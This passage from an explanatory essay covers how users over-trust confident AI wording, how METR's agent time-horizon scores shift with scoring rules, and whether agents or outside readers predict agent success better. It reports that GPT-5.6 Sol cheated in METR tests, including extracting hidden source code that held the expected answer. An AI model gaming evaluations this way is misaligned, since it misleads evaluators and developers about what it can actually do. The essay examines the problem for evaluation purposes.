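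### What users take from the words

Users tend to overestimate how often language models are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which comes from its calculations and not from its wording. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did.

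Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This is a particular problem for agents, which can easily produce a page of fluent detail about a repair that doesn't work. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgments improved on both measures. This fix works only if the model's internal confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct. They tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, not tasks with many steps.

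Readers also respond strongly to the words a model uses about itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

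People relied on "I would answer it's" as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", even though the first phrase makes no claim of certainty. So a designer can't make a statement neutral just by leaving out any mention of confidence. The gap in reliance between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is also a problem, because a model could easily use either phrase for the same chance of being right.

In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues studied how expressions such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect reliance and trust, and a follow-up in 2025 examined explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a model's answers. An agent's report may contain all of these, and a developer may respond to any of them. If she follows the wording as closely as people did in these experiments, she will do too little checking on the jobs where an agent that always sounds sure fails.

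### The same agent under different standards

Outside tests avoid the problem of wording, but their results depend heavily on the competency standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that METR's 50 percent time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can run.

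On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. "This agent can do tasks that take a person nearly five hours" would be a fair summary of the first figure, but a developer who gave the agent an afternoon's work on that basis should expect it to fail about half the time. If she could accept only one failure in five, she would need to keep to tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

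The result also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had from any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
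|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and is closest to what a developer wants, since copying an expected answer would not stop her shop from charging people twice. But some attempts that ended in cheating might have succeeded without it, and the method depends on detecting the cheating.

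An agent asked about its own abilities could truthfully repeat any of the three estimates, so a reader would need to know how METR treated cheating to interpret its answer.

### Who should make the statement?

There is only weak evidence that language-model agents have information about themselves that nobody else has, which would be a reason to ask them about their own competence. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the most advanced models predicted their own behavior on tests of traits such as flattery, but their predictions matched smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. The predictions apparently reflected how AI models behave in general.

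*rTaste* more directly compares the agents with an outside reader, a language model that saw only the source paper and the written plans for each agent's experiments. The reader's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the agents that had designed the experiments. The average forecast of six such readers was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.192 for the agents. A developer could therefore ask several other models for a forecast instead of the agent and lose little accuracy.

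Several models can still make the same mistake. Kaddour and colleagues' three models predicted, before work started, whether the agent would succeed. They agreed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of these agreements were correct. Telling the models to search finished work for bugs reduced agreement to 44 percent of cases, and 38 percent of those agreements were correct.

The search for bugs also lowered the estimates, as the first table shows. One model gave a repair to a library website an 85 percent chance of working when it simply reviewed the repair. When told to look for problems, it found that another part of the program would drop the new information, and gave 25 percent. The repair failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the search lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. The other two models lowered their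 estimates more for bad repairs, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

Training may work better than instructions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on text games and a simulated shopping site, and rewarded it for forecasts close to the results. Its score for separating successes from failures rose from about chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. A formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output did better in two of the three settings, which makes the gain less impressive. Some of the model's ability remained after Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length.

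In a further test on live tasks, the trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its predictions would be good enough to help a developer decide whether to assign it a task, but not whether to stop an attempt already under way. The model was small and several generations old, so the result may not apply to current agents.

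A separate predictor doesn't have to be a language model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of succeeding at a task with a difficulty of 0, and a 27 percent chance at one with a difficulty of 2. The program has to estimate a new task's difficulty from its features. *Agent psychometrics* tests such predictions on tasks the program hasn't seen, and compares them with using each agent's average success rate. Kaddour and colleagues' agents would have failed this comparison.

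An outside evaluator can look for cheating and check results against a standard the agent didn't choose. But evaluators aren't always fully independent. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR says this requirement didn't change its conclusions. An evaluator's test tasks may also differ from the developer's.

For the online shop, the best source of a forecast would therefore be a record of similar repairs to the shop's own code, scored by someone other than the agent. The agent's text would still be useful for pointing out what might go wrong. A statement that combined the two might read:

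"Of the last 40 repairs like this one, 14 passed the shop's tests. The true rate is probably between 22 and 51 percent. The agent warns that it can't test real card payments."
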